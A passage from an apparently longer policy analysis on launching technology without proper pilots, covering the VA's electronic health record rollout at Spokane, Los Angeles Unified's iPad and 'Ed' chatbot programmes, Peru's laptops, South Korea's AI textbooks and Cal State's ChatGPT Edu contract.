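Some of the risks were public before Congress acted. In 2005 Ross Koppel, a sociologist, and his colleagues published a study of a teaching hospital whose doctors had long ordered medicines by computer. They interviewed, observed and surveyed staff, and found that the system made some mistakes easier to make. Doctors had to look through several screens to see everything a patient was taking, and some mistook the dose sizes that the pharmacy stocked for recommended doses. The researchers did not compare the number of patients injured under the computer system with the number injured under paper orders, so the study cannot show that the hospital had become more dangerous overall.

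In 2005 Yong Han and colleagues reported on children transferred to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh for specialist care. The hospital had installed computerized order entry very quickly, and these children's death rate was higher in the following months than before. Staff had previously begun ordering treatment while a child was still on the way, but the new system made them wait until the child had arrived and been registered, a delay that matters when a child is critically ill. The study compared one hospital before and after the change, so something else could have contributed to the rise.

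Doctors at a children's hospital in Seattle then compared deaths in their intensive care unit before and after they introduced order entry, and found no such increase. So the increase in Pittsburgh probably came from how the hospital had combined the software with its own way of working. Another hospital could not have relied on a good result in Seattle to show that its own ambulance crews, pharmacy and wards would cope.

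In a 2018 national study of deaths among older Medicare patients, Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein found that hospitals with more electronic functions at the start of the period had somewhat higher death rates, but that those rates fell as the functions matured. The pattern fits the idea that staff need time to learn and adjust a system, although hospitals that install more software may differ in other ways. If that explanation is right, a hospital that judged a new system on its first few months could reject one that would later save lives. Patients treated in those months also bear most of the risk, which is a reason to start at one site and apply its lessons at later ones.

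### Spokane, 2020

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides care for more than 9 million veterans, did introduce its new record system in one place first. It had used its own system for over 30 years and had abandoned three attempts to modernise it since 2001. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026) describes the fourth attempt in testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In June 2017 the VA secretary announced that the department would buy the same commercial system as the Department of Defense, so that one system would hold a person's records from military service onwards. VA signed the contract in May 2018 with Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. The Department of Defense had begun using the system only in 2017, at four sites in Washington state.

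The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) planned to install its new electronic health record system across its hospitals over ten years. This was a staged rollout rather than a pilot, because VA had chosen the system for all of its hospitals before any of them had tried it. Staff tested the system before the launch, but in February 2021 the Government Accountability Office was still urging VA to fix critical and high-severity problems found in testing before moving to new locations.

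The VA medical center in Spokane, Washington, switched to the new system in October 2020. Four days later a staff member reported lost orders, which led to the discovery of the software's "unknown queue". *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA's Office of Inspector General, explains the fault. The menu of destinations for a scan or follow-up visit included some that the software did not recognise as valid for that kind of order. When a doctor chose one of these, the software accepted the doctor's signature as usual but sent the order, without warning, to a queue that the intended clinic could not see. The software failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders this way between the launch and June 2021.

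In one case, a clinician ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The order went to the queue and nobody arranged the visit. The patient later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and was hospitalized. VA's clinical reviewers assessed 1,286 events and concluded that 149 had harmed patients, two seriously, 52 moderately and 95 slightly.

The deputy secretary at the time disputed parts of this account. He mainly blamed human error, and argued that about 77% of the orders were for radiology studies and had not really gone unfilled. If he was right about those, the number of lost orders was closer to 2,500, but that would not reduce the 149 cases of harm. He also wanted a comparison with unfilled orders in the old system. The inspectors rejected this because the old system warned doctors about invalid orders and would not let them sign. The new fault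 was a different kind of failure, as the inspectors said, but a trial with comparison hospitals could still have shown whether patients as a whole were missing more care than before.

Spokane had other problems besides the queue. A VA patient safety team sent there in 2021 listed 60 concerns, and VA OIG found that the new system had inaccurate medication lists and wrongly discontinued some medicines.

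### Why VA went on

Spokane worked well as a place to find faults. Staff found the queue within days, and it affected far fewer patients than if every VA hospital had switched at once. VA stopped for a review in 2021. Late that year, officials told senior leaders that the queue had harmed patients, but VA still switched over four more sites in Washington, Ohio and Oregon in March, April and June 2022.

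One reason was that VA believed it had dealt with the problem. Cerner had removed many of the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022, a month before the next launch. Both steps helped but did not fix the fault, and in May 2022 a VA health official told Cerner that they were inadequate. The following month the head of the modernisation office told inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average. When the inspectors checked that morning, they found 522.

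The people responsible for the rollout also reported on its safety. The deputy secretary did not mention harm when he testified to Congress in November 2021, and in April 2022 the head of the modernisation office testified that there was no evidence the system had harmed any patient. VA had planned an independent assessment of the system in everyday use, and in 2023 GAO asked VA to revive that plan. As of August 2026, VA had not done so.

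VA would also have found it hard to turn back. It had already bought the new system and wanted to retire the old one, and every hospital that switched raised the cost of going back. Because this was a staged rollout, the department did not have to justify continuing.

After the 2022 launches, users complained more about safety and reliability, and in April 2023 VA halted further installations to fix problems at the five sites already using the system. The one exception was a hospital in North Chicago that VA runs jointly with the Department of Defense, which switched in March 2024.

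### The restart in 2026

VA announced in December 2024 that it would resume installing the system, beginning with four hospitals in Michigan. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (18 November 2026) reports that VA then installed it at 13 sites in six months, whereas the first six sites had taken about three and a half years. The department plans 26 more in 2027 and intends to finish all of the roughly 170 sites by 2031.

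The later sites had advantages over Spokane. VA had spent three years on repairs, and GAO found no critical or high-severity test problems outstanding at the later hospitals. *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (Will, 2026) reports that Doug Collins, the VA secretary, credits the decision to standardise about 90% of the product across hospitals. He said the last two launches of the year, in Anchorage and Cleveland, had no problems.

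The evidence for that confidence is thin so far. VA officials told GAO that the Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets, but these are the department's own figures, and a survey of users was not finished. By November VA had still not fully carried out 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations. *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause* (Graham, 2026) reports that the association wanted independent safety reviews, and repairs at the hospitals already using the system, before any more hospitals switched.

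The fast pace weakens the protection of a staged rollout, because harm that takes months to trace will not stop the next wave, though a fault that staff notice at once still may. Officials had argued that switching several hospitals at once would save effort and help them share good practice, according to Healthcare Dive. A member of Congress worried that officials would overlook problems, and Harris warned about the demands of testing four sites together. At Spokane the lost orders came to light in four days, but VA did not begin its clinical review of the harm until about eight months after launch, and senior leaders heard the results even later. In 2026 the department switched all 13 hospitals in less time than it had taken to begin that review.

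The cost has risen along with the pace. In 2026, VA raised the ceiling on Oracle's contract from $10 billion to $27 billion, which angered members of Congress who said they had not known how much of the total would go to the company. *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) gives an estimated cost of $56.5 billion for the whole programme. Federal auditors were still waiting for the records behind that figure. Asked about going back, Collins said, "I don’t have an option. This is what we use now."

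## Tablets and laptops for every pupil in Los Angeles and Peru

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, also chose one product for every pupil before most of its schools had tried it. In June 2013 its board approved the first purchase of iPads, and officials planned to give one to each of about 650,000 pupils by the end of 2014. Unlike VA, the district gave up its goal within two years. Peru's government had begun handing out laptops on a comparable scale a few years earlier, and economists ran a randomised trial there.

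### How Los Angeles chose the iPad

In a 2012 speech to school administrators, Los Angeles superintendent John Deasy promised every pupil a tablet. The full plan would have cost $1.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supt. Deasy's early and avid support of iPads under intense scrutiny* (2014). About $500 million of that was for tablets and software, and the rest was for wireless internet and other infrastructure. Each tablet would come with digital lessons in mathematics and English from the publisher Pearson.

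Officials had a deadline because California had adopted the Common Core, new standards for what pupils should learn, and pupils would soon take the state's new tests on computers. Deasy also thought it wrong for poor children to wait for equipment that richer children already had. "This is a civil rights issue," he said in October 2013. Kerchner (2014), in *Los Angeles iPad Story Keeps Growing; Critics More Pointed*, objected that such language made a nuanced discussion impossible, and suggested that a district short of money might hire more high school counsellors first. The district answered such suggestions by saying that the money came from bonds for school buildings and equipment, which it could not spend on salaries.

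The district ran some small trials before it bought anything. In spring 2012, two schools tried an early version of Pearson's lessons while researchers watched the classes. Officials then discussed a larger, paid pilot for the autumn, but it never happened. In *Common Core Technology Project*, a memo to the board, Deasy (2014) explained that the new standards and tests were less than a year away and that he did not want "any more pilots where some youths would have an advantage over others".

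A British minister had raised the same objection with Jowell's panel. The objection has some force, but acting on it didn't lead to equal treatment in Los Angeles, because the district could not equip every school at once and 47 schools got their iPads first. Their pupils had the advantage that Deasy wanted to avoid, and the district had lost the chance to learn from a trial before it chose a product.

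In late 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times, Deasy also approved a trial on 13 campuses with Apple as the only vendor. Deasy said the programme behind the trial predated his arrival. Because all the pupils had iPads, the trial could not show whether laptops would have worked better.

That November Deasy took his plan to the independent panel that oversees the district's bond spending. Its members asked why the district should take 25 years to pay for devices that would last about three, and the plan did not get enough votes. The panel later approved a smaller version.

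Bidding opened in March 2013 and drew 13 proposals. More than 30 people scored them, and pupils and teachers at three sites tried devices from various companies, according to Education Week (2013). All three finalists offered Pearson's lessons, so by then the choice was mainly between devices. Mark Hovatter, who ran the purchase, said in *Q&A* (Herold, 2013) that the district had "forced a marriage" between Apple and Pearson so that it could hold one party responsible. Apple first asked for $1,125 per tablet. The district then cut the contract from five years to three, and the price fell to about $679, or $768 with taxes and fees.

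Vendors had been close to these decisions. Deasy had appeared in an Apple promotional video more than a year before bidding opened. He said he had stayed out of the bidding because he owned a few Apple shares. His deputy, Jaime Aquino, had once worked for Pearson. *LAUSD officials had close ties with Apple, Pearson execs, records show* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) quotes 2012 emails in which Aquino told Pearson that the district would need to make sure the company's bid was the lowest. Deasy called this standard advice to any bidder. In the same exchange, Aquino doubted that the district could legally sign before reviewing the finished lessons for each grade.

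These contacts look bad, but the terms of sale were not especially tempting. The district would get a discount of $13.5 million, about 3%, only after spending $400 million (Romo, 2013, *School Board Seems Surprised by Its Own iPad Deal*). The hurry came from the district's leaders, who had a testing deadline to meet and a promise to keep.

### Whether the first 47 schools were a pilot

On paper, the district could still reconsider after the first phase. THE Journal's *LAUSD Approves Phase 1 Districtwide 1:1 iPad Initiative* (2013) reported that the district would evaluate the first 47 schools during the autumn before asking for money for the rest. If the board agreed, another 200 schools would follow in January 2014 and all the others by the next autumn. The board had approved only $50 million for the first phase, so it had not committed to the whole programme.

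Officials did not treat the first phase as a test. Hovatter told Herold in September 2013 that it was not a pilot, and that they were "absolutely convinced" they needed to commit fully as quickly as possible. Scott Folsom, who represented parents on the bond panel, told Romo that Deasy had promoted the plan as unstoppable and was now calling the first phase an experiment. By June 2014 the district was also calling it a pilot programme on its website.

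The timetable supports Hovatter's description. Two elementary schools received the first iPads in late August 2013, and 22 of the 47 schools did not get theirs until about October, which left barely a term before the planned expansion in January. The board did not order an outside evaluation until November, when all but four of the schools had their devices. In January 2014 it approved the next phases, at an estimated cost of $115 million, but the evaluators did not visit a classroom until May.

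The first phase was therefore the start of a staged rollout that the board could stop. In November 2013 the board slowed the expansion and told the district to try laptops in up to seven high schools. It did so after bad publicity and questions from its own members, before anyone had measured whether the iPads helped pupils learn.

### What went wrong, and who noticed

Students found the first fault within days of receiving their iPads, when some at Roosevelt High School worked out how to delete the security filter and browse the web freely. The Los Angeles Times counted nearly 300 students who had done this, while the district's evaluators later put the number at 185 across three high schools. The district collected the tablets in those schools and stopped pupils everywhere from taking them home. Keeping the tablets at school protected them but removed much of the reason for giving each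 child one.

In October 2013, Education Week's reporters showed that Pearson's curriculum contained only a few sample lessons for each grade. The district and Pearson defended the curriculum. *L.A. School iPad Deal With Apple, Pearson Critiqued in Board Report* (Cavanagh, 2014) reports that a school board committee later learned that lessons and whole units were still missing in every grade in March 2014, eight months after the contract award. The committee also learned that between $150 and $300 of the price of each tablet had gone to Pearson.

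Deasy disputed the committee's account, writing that the state had approved Pearson's mathematics course for the lower grades and would not have accepted a partial one. But the evaluators heard at nearly every school they visited that the promised lessons had not been available during the year.

### One classroom in 245

The evaluators came from the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a non-profit research organisation. For their first report, *Evaluation of the Common Core Technology Project* (Margolin, Haynes and colleagues, 2014), they visited 19 schools in May 2014 and watched 245 classrooms for 12 to 15 minutes each. They saw only one class using Pearson's lessons, a mixed fourth- and fifth-grade class working on fractions.

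This figure became the best-known fact about the programme, but one in 192 is fairer, because four of the 19 schools, with 53 of the classrooms, were not taking part. Some of those 192 classes were studying science or history, which the lessons did not cover. The visits also took place in the last month of the school year, when some schools had already put their iPads away. Even so, if a tenth of the 192 classes had been using the lessons, the visitors should have seen about 19.

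Teachers did not use the lessons partly because many were missing, pupils forgot their login details, and the app took a long time to download. Only about 42% of the staff who received an iPad had attended the training. The district could not use the bonds to train teachers, which made this worse. It had hired 14 specialists to help schools with the technology, but the rules let them work only with a small leadership team at each school, and they spent most of their time on technical problems.

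Observers saw iPads in use in 48% of classrooms in the programme's schools, compared with 6% in four schools outside it. But teachers most often used classroom technology to show the whole class a document, much as they would have used an overhead projector.

Margolin and colleagues also saw that the district's method would not scale. One administrator estimated that staff needed about five minutes to set up each tablet. That is about 2,500 hours for the first 30,000 pupils and 54,000 hours for all 650,000. Within a term, a trial in a handful of schools would have exposed this problem, the missing lessons and the trouble with logins.

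The second report, *Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative* (Margolin, Heppen and colleagues, 2015), drew on visits to 85 classrooms in 11 schools in early 2015. Teachers and pupils seemed to use the technology more often than a year before, but in the same ways, and they still made little use of Pearson's lessons. The evaluators mostly picked schools where the devices were used often, so the typical school probably used them less.

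Margolin and colleagues noticed that some of the schools making the best progress had received their devices late, and suggested that a few of these schools had benefited from the time to plan. These are only a handful of cases, but they go against Deasy's view that waiting could only hurt pupils.

The evaluators had also planned to study test scores, attendance and behaviour, but they dropped this because the programme kept changing and most of the results were not yet available. The district therefore spent two years putting devices into schools without finding out whether pupils learned more with them.

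### What Los Angeles cancelled

Deasy suspended the Apple contract on 25 August 2014, days after news organisations published the 2012 emails. By then the district had bought about 109,000 tablets, including 47,000 that it wanted for the state tests and bought without Pearson's lessons. Deasy resigned in October. Steve Zimmer, a board member, told the Los Angeles Times that his job had been to balance urgency with scrutiny and that he had never failed more at it.

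In December the FBI collected 20 boxes of documents on the purchase, and the new superintendent, Ramon Cortines, postponed the next deliveries to pupils. In February 2015 Cortines announced that the district could not afford a device for every pupil, which ended the original plan. Two months later the district asked Apple to refund the cost of Pearson's lessons.

The district kept the devices in schools. A task force it set up to draw lessons reported that more than 75,000 pupils had received a device since 2013 (LAUSD, *ITI Task Force Recommendations*, 2016). The staged rollout limited the loss, because the district had spent about $61 million on tablets and storage carts out of the roughly $500 million it had planned for tablets and software.

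### Peru's laptops

Peru's government became the largest customer of One Laptop per Child, a project to supply cheap, sturdy laptops to children in poor countries. It started handing out the laptops in 2008, many of them to small schools in rural areas where few families owned a computer. Much like Deasy, it wanted to give poor children what richer ones had.

Julian Cristia, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, and his colleagues ran a trial in about 320 rural primary schools, some of which were randomly chosen to receive laptops. In those schools, the number of computers rose from about one for every eight pupils to more than one per pupil. After some 15 months, the children there were using computers far more, both at school and at home, but they scored no better in mathematics or language than children in the comparison schools. They did slightly better on tests of general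 reasoning, verbal fluency and mental speed.

These results could have helped the government decide how many laptops to buy, but Cristia and his colleagues published them in 2012, when it had already bought more than 800,000. As with the American trial of electronic health records, the study had a sound comparison group but came too late to inform the spending.

*Laptops in the Long Run*, a later study by Cristia and others, followed more than 500 rural schools and their pupils through 2019, long enough to address the objection that 15 months was too short for teachers to change how they teach. It found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing school or going to university, and some signs that pupils in the laptop schools moved up through the grades more slowly. The children had become better at using computers, but the early gains in general reasoning did not last. Teachers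 had received some training but still made little use of the laptops in class.

Waiting ten years for such a result would be unreasonable, but the 15-month results for mathematics and language were already similar, so a pilot of about two years would have given the government most of the information it needed. The laptops could do many things, as a chatbot can, but Cristia and his colleagues found useful outcomes to measure, which is further evidence against the capability explanation.

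### "Ed", 2024

In March 2024 Los Angeles Unified, under another superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, launched a chatbot called Ed. It was meant to be a personal assistant for each pupil, answering questions about grades, attendance and schoolwork, and to help parents too. The district opened it first to pupils at about 100 of its lowest-performing schools and planned to extend it to the others. The supplier was AllHere, a small start-up whose earlier product texted families about attendance. Its contract was worth up to $6 million over five years.

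In June, about three months after the launch, AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave because of its finances, and the district switched the chatbot off. The district had paid the company about $3 million.

The district had applied some of the lessons of the iPads by risking far less money and beginning with a limited number of schools. But it again announced a product for everybody before a trial had shown that it helped pupils, and again chose one that its only supplier had not finished or proved elsewhere. In 2013 the district had required bidders to have experience with large school systems. The board's committee criticised that rule for shutting out competitors, but a similar one might have kept AllHere out.

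A classroom trial would probably not have revealed that AllHere was running out of money. The district could have learned that only by examining the company's accounts. A longer trial would still have helped, because the company would have failed while only a few schools were using Ed and before Carvalho had promised it to the whole district.

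## South Korea's AI textbooks

In March 2025, some South Korean schools began teaching mathematics, English and computer science with "AI digital textbooks". The Ministry of Education had planned to require them in every school, starting with four year groups, and to add more subjects and ages until 2028. The National Assembly took away their status as textbooks after one term. In December 2025 the Board of Audit and Inspection, the national auditor, reported that the ministry had introduced the textbooks without a pilot.

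### What the books did

In its June 2023 plan, *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)*, the ministry required every textbook to offer ten services. The software would diagnose what pupils had understood, recommend suitable exercises and provide an "AI tutor" that gave hints and answered questions. Teachers would get help with planning lessons, tools for rearranging the content and a record of each pupil's work. Parents would have a dashboard. On one sample screen, a third-grader who gets 55% of two-digit subtractions right sees a message that learning to borrow should raise this to 80%.

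These products were only partly general-purpose AI. According to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea*, they used generative AI to make content for each pupil, and the ministry listed generative AI in its plan as one of the technologies it hoped for, along with virtual reality and the metaverse. But publishers built each title for one subject and one age group, and adaptive-learning software already provided most of the ten services, such as spotting weak points and choosing the next exercise, before chatbots.

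The ministry therefore had a specific outcome to test, whether pupils learned more mathematics or English. Its own plan proposed linking the books' data to national achievement tests, so the capability explanation does not fit this case.

The ministry had also piloted simpler digital textbooks, for social studies and science, in 296 schools from 2014 to 2017. It studied their effects and extended them to ordinary schools in 2018. In 2022, only 13% of pupils in the upper years of elementary school, 15% in middle schools and 9% in high schools opened the digital books. The plan attributed the low use partly to books that differed too little from the printed ones and could not adapt to each pupil, and it proposed AI as the remedy.

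### Seven meetings and a fixed date

In January 2023 the ministry announced that schools would start using AI textbooks in 2025. According to the auditor's account in Asia Economy's *Board of Audit and Inspection*, officials made the decision in seven internal meetings without seeking outside opinions. They held 22 forums, workshops and other meetings around the detailed plans that year, but did not ask pupils, parents or teachers whether schools should have the books, when to introduce them or whether to make them compulsory.

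On 31 August 2023 the ministry invited publishers to submit books for evaluation. It did not supply key technical standards until December, and publishers who had started work without them had to redesign their systems. According to Rest of World, Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who opposed the programme, said the AI books took 12 months to develop, three to review and three to prepare for schools, compared with 18, nine and six for printed textbooks.

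The ministry had planned to announce the approved books by the end of August 2024 but did not do so until 29 November. It approved 76 titles from 12 applicants. Schools received copies to inspect in December, and the school year began in March.

The rollout was nominally staged, with 18 books in the first year and 96 by 2028. But the plan required publishers to finish the 2026 books by May 2025, two months after pupils started using the 2025 ones. The ministry intended to study the results, with about 880 teachers as monitors and research over one, three, five and ten years, but all of this would begin after the launch.

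### The case for speed

The ministry's argument began with class sizes. A teacher with dozens of pupils ends up teaching to the average one, and the plan cited the psychologist Benjamin Bloom's 1984 work on one-to-one teaching as a better method that no school could afford. Families' spending on private tuition had been rising, which left poorer children further behind. If AI could give every child something like a tutor, each year of delay would leave another year group without one.

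The government also wanted to be first. *AI 디지털교과서 검정 체제 개선 및 개발 확산 지원 연구 보고서*, a report from a state science foundation (윤, 박 and colleagues, 2023), describes the policy as the world's first full introduction of AI textbooks into public education. When the minister, Lee Ju-ho, announced the approved titles, he asked everyone to unite "during this golden time to transform classrooms and schools" (Asia Economy, *AI Digital Textbooks Excluded from Korean Language and Technology & Home Economics*).

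The superintendents who run education in the country's 17 regions asked the ministry to slow down. In a letter on 16 October 2024, their council requested more money, better teacher training and fewer new subjects from 2026. Money was a particular grievance because the ministry expected the regions to pay for the subscriptions out of their general grants, at an estimated 336 billion won in 2025 and 1.07 trillion won in 2028. The auditor later found that the ministry had told the regions this without consulting them first.

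The superintendents accepted the 2025 start and did not ask for a pilot. Lee gave them much of what they wanted on later subjects, dropping the books for Korean and for technology and home economics and delaying those for social studies and science in elementary and middle schools by a year. But he would not move the first launch. According to Asia Economy's *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal"*, he told the Assembly that the ministry was about to choose the publishers, so changes were impossible, and that studies worldwide had already verified the effectiveness of digital textbooks in the subjects in that launch.

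That last claim is weak support for the launch. Good results from other software in other countries can justify trying something similar, but they can't show whether Korean teachers would use 76 products that the ministry had not yet approved.

### The trials of 2024 and 2025

Some accounts describe a pilot. The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* lists, under "pilot testing", trials of AI courseware and textbook prototypes in selected schools before the launch. A timeline in Breezeinflow's *South Korea Reverses AI Textbook Policy After Public and Legal Pushback* describes pupils using the textbooks themselves in spring 2024. That cannot be right, because the ministry approved no textbooks until that November. The timeline names the same year groups and subjects as the 2025 launch, so it probably dates the launch a year too early.

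The courseware trial did take place, but with other AI teaching software, since the textbooks did not yet exist. From September 2023 the ministry followed 1,049 pupils in schools it had designated as digital leaders or research schools. Their average score for using learning strategies rose from 3.55 to 3.86, and their score for self-regulation from 3.59 to 3.71. These scores measure how pupils study, so they do not show whether the pupils got better at mathematics or English. The ministry reported no comparison group, so the rise could have come from keen teachers or from pupils growing a year older.

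Shortly before the launch, the ministry also arranged what it called a pilot operation of the approved books. Asia Economy's *AI Textbook Pilot Operation Date Changed Three Times* reports that an official letter to education offices, teachers and schools that had already adopted the books scheduled it for 22 January to 21 February 2025. The dates then changed three times because of delays in choosing books and agreeing on prices. The 2023 plan had promised a longer review of about six months, in which teachers would check that the books worked reliably and suited their lessons. Late approvals left barely three months for this, and the auditor judged the reviews insufficient.

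The Board told the ministry to use pilot operations to verify the effectiveness of any new type of textbook and to identify its problems. By that standard, neither of the earlier tests counted as a pilot, because the courseware trial tested different products and the checks in early 2025 came too late to affect anything except technical repairs. The first term of 2025 was not a pilot either, although Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, calls it one. By then the ministry had supplied devices to all four year groups and set publishers to work on the next year's books.

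### The first term

Pupils noticed faults immediately. Ko Ho-dam, a high school student on Jeju Island, told Rest of World that technical problems delayed all his classes and that the lessons were not adapted to his level. Parents, teachers and other pupils complained of factual errors and extra work.

The Assembly asked for an audit in February 2025, before the term began, and the Board's inspectors examined the programme in June. The ministry had by then made the books optional, so the inspectors looked at log-in records from March to the end of May in schools that had chosen to use them. On average, 8.1% of pupils had used a book on at least ten of about 60 school days, a threshold of less than once a week, and 60% had never logged in. The worst figures came from the first year of high school, where 73% of pupils had never opened the English book and 71% the mathematics one.

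Late starts may explain part of this. According to Asia Economy's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts, 17% of Schools Nationwide*, only 2,027 of 11,785 schools had completed the formal steps to adopt a book by mid-February, although about a third said they meant to. But a school that started a few weeks late could still have used the book on ten days by the end of May.

In July the Board surveyed 513 English and mathematics teachers in the participating schools and found that 85.5% had never used the books or had stopped. In high schools only 5.4% were still using them. The most common reason, cited by 53%, was that the product was just a digital version of the printed book. The ministry had made the same complaint about the previous generation. By July a new president had promised to end the programme, which may have discouraged some teachers, but the log-in records predate his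 election.

In a more favorable survey by the publishers and the Korea Textbook Association, more than 75% of teachers who actively used the books found them useful (Financial News, *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"*, 2025). Both surveys can be accurate, because teachers who dislike a product tend to stop using it, so they aren't counted as active users. Kim Cha-myung, an elementary school teacher near Seoul, told Rest of World that the books saved him time and helped struggling pupils. He also thought the government should have tested them first and expanded their use gradually.

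The audit measured use, and it cannot show whether the pupils who did use the books learned more.

### What a one-term pilot would have shown

A small trial would have revealed most of the same problems. If 8% of pupils used the books regularly, a trial the size of the courseware one, with 1,049 pupils, would have had about 85 regular users, and the ministry could have asked their teachers why. Even smaller studies can detect neglect on this scale. Stanford SCALE's *Study* describes two randomised trials in which about 350 American elementary pupils were expected to use an AI reading tutor for two half-hour sessions a week. The pupils didn't use it much, even though their districts had set aside time for it.

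One term would have been too short to measure the effect on private tuition or on the gap between rich and poor pupils. It would probably not have established the effect on test scores either, because there is little to measure when most pupils never log in.

A trial confined to the ministry's designated digital schools could have made the books look popular, because those schools probably had more enthusiastic teachers than most. Something similar may have happened with the older digital books, which earned good reviews in official research and then went largely unused.

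A trial would have delayed the textbooks by one year. They were approved in November 2024, so a trial from March to July 2025 would have produced results in time for schools to choose books for March 2026. Publishers could have used the year to fix the faults.

### What ended the programme

The Assembly first voted to strip the books of textbook status in December 2024, before any class had used them. The Democratic Party, then in opposition, drafted the bill, and the acting president vetoed it. He was in office because the Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government had made the textbooks its main education reform, after Yoon declared martial law in December. In January the ministry partly gave way to the opposition and let schools decide for a year whether to use the books.

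Schools' decisions closely followed regional politics. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education* reports that 98% of schools in Daegu, where Yoon had won 75% of the vote, adopted at least one of the textbooks, compared with only 8% in the more liberal city of Sejong. A gap that large is unlikely to come from schools judging the products independently.

Yoon lost office in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung, who had promised to rescind the policy, won the election in June, and on 4 August his party passed a new version of the law without opposition support. The auditor published its findings on 17 December, four months after the law took effect.

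A change of government ended the programme before the systematic evidence arrived. The opponents still had reasonable grounds for concern. More than 56,000 people signed a 2024 parents' petition asking for scientific studies first, and 98.5% of 2,626 teachers in a union survey called their training insufficient. Ko Min-jung, a Democratic lawmaker, wanted the government to decide only after pilot projects. But if Yoon had stayed in power, low use might not have stopped the books, because the ministry had offered schools a choice for only one year and had kept the older digital books going for years with few readers.

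When the books lost their textbook status, schools no longer had funding for subscriptions. The share of schools using the books fell from 37% in the first term to 19% in the second.

### The publishers' money

The auditor put public spending on the preparations at 1.41 trillion won between 2023 and 2025, about $900 million at mid-2026 exchange rates. That included many things schools can still use, such as devices. The publishers say they invested another 800 billion won, which produced far less that is still useful.

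The publishers spent this money because they expected a guaranteed market. In October 2023 the ministry told them that every school would have to adopt the books. Its plan had already suggested how to set the price: each publisher would spread its total cost over the expected years of use and its expected number of pupils. That number was about 400,000 per year group divided by the number of publishers. With ten publishers, each could expect 40,000 pupils per year group. If only 30% of schools took part, each could expect 12,000 and would need to charge more than three times as much to recover the same cost.

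The ministry set the deadline and recruited the sellers, which is almost the reverse of vendor pressure. By October 2024 the minister was citing the approval process he had set up for the sellers as a reason the launch could not change. Ko accused the government of serving the education-technology industry, and the plan was meant to build up that industry, even arranging "matching days" to introduce publishers to technology companies.

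Publishers first sued in April 2025 over the switch to voluntary adoption. In July 2026, a Seoul court dismissed that case without ruling on its merits, and the publishers were considering an appeal (이데일리, *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"*, 2026). In August, a court dismissed another case, brought by the publisher Chunjae Textbook over the ministry's notice on subscription fees, also without ruling on its merits (박, *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*, 2026).

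The larger claims are still unresolved. In November 2025 publishers filed a constitutional complaint, arguing that the change in the law had betrayed their legitimate trust in the government. *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds* (Hong, 2026) reports that they expected to wait at least two years for a ruling. On 23 June 2026 more than ten of them therefore sued the ministry for about 200 billion won in damages. They had agreed to keep the suit quiet because they still sell to the same schools and education offices. If they win, taxpayers will owe compensation on top of the 1.41 trillion won, and governments will have another reason to hesitate before withdrawing a product they have made compulsory. If the ministry had instead paid a few publishers to take part in a trial, it would have owed much less when it changed its mind.

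Chunjae Textbook began cutting staff in March 2026 and blamed the cuts on losses from the policy change. Another company, Woongjin Thinkbig, left the AI textbook business. In late November, *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026) reported that education-technology firms had laid off developers and were cutting back on hiring and new investment, while a law to support the industry had stalled.

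## ChatGPT for all of California State University

In February 2025, a month before South Korean schools began using AI textbooks, California State University (Cal State) announced that it would give ChatGPT to all its students and staff. Cal State is the largest public four-year university system in the United States, and at the time it had 23 campuses, about 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. Unlike the South Korean ministry, it did not have to commission a product, because OpenAI already sold one and many students already used the free version. Cal State bought ChatGPT Edu, which has higher usage limits than the free version and privacy terms written for universities. Nobody had to use it, and lecturers could still ban AI from their courses.

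### The contract

Officials in the chancellor's office, which runs the Cal State system, made the decision. *A dirty secret in disguise* (DeHoyos, 2026), an opinion piece in a student newspaper, reports that the chief procurement officer signed the contract on 17 January 2025. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026) reports that officials revealed the deal at a trustees' meeting later that month, and that student leaders learned of it from the press release in February.

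Cal State did not invite competing bids. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* describes an internal document that advised officials to justify this by calling the deal essential to the university's AI strategy. Ed Clark, the chief information officer, said that Cal State had talked to several companies and that only OpenAI had offered a price the university could afford for everyone.

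The price was low. According to public records in LAist's *Inside Cal State's big $17 million bet on ChatGPT for all*, Cal State paid about $1.9 million for 40,000 users from January to June 2025, then $15 million for 500,000 users over the following year. That is roughly $8 per user per month in the first period and $2.50 in the second. The contract database Starbridge lists a University of Maryland order, also from 2025, for a similar OpenAI product at $30 per user per month. Discounts this steep make a small trial look like poor value, but even at Maryland's price, a year's trial with 1,000 people would have cost $360,000, about 2% of what Cal State spent.

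Cal State committed itself to 500,000 accounts before it saw how anyone used the first 40,000, because a single agreement covered both the first six months and the period that followed. The first six months were therefore a stage of the rollout rather than a pilot. Staff generally got access first, but each campus chose its own dates. CSU Channel Islands, one of the smallest campuses, planned to give access to staff by the beginning of April and to students in July. San Diego State opened ChatGPT Edu to students just before the summer break.

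### What Cal State did before signing

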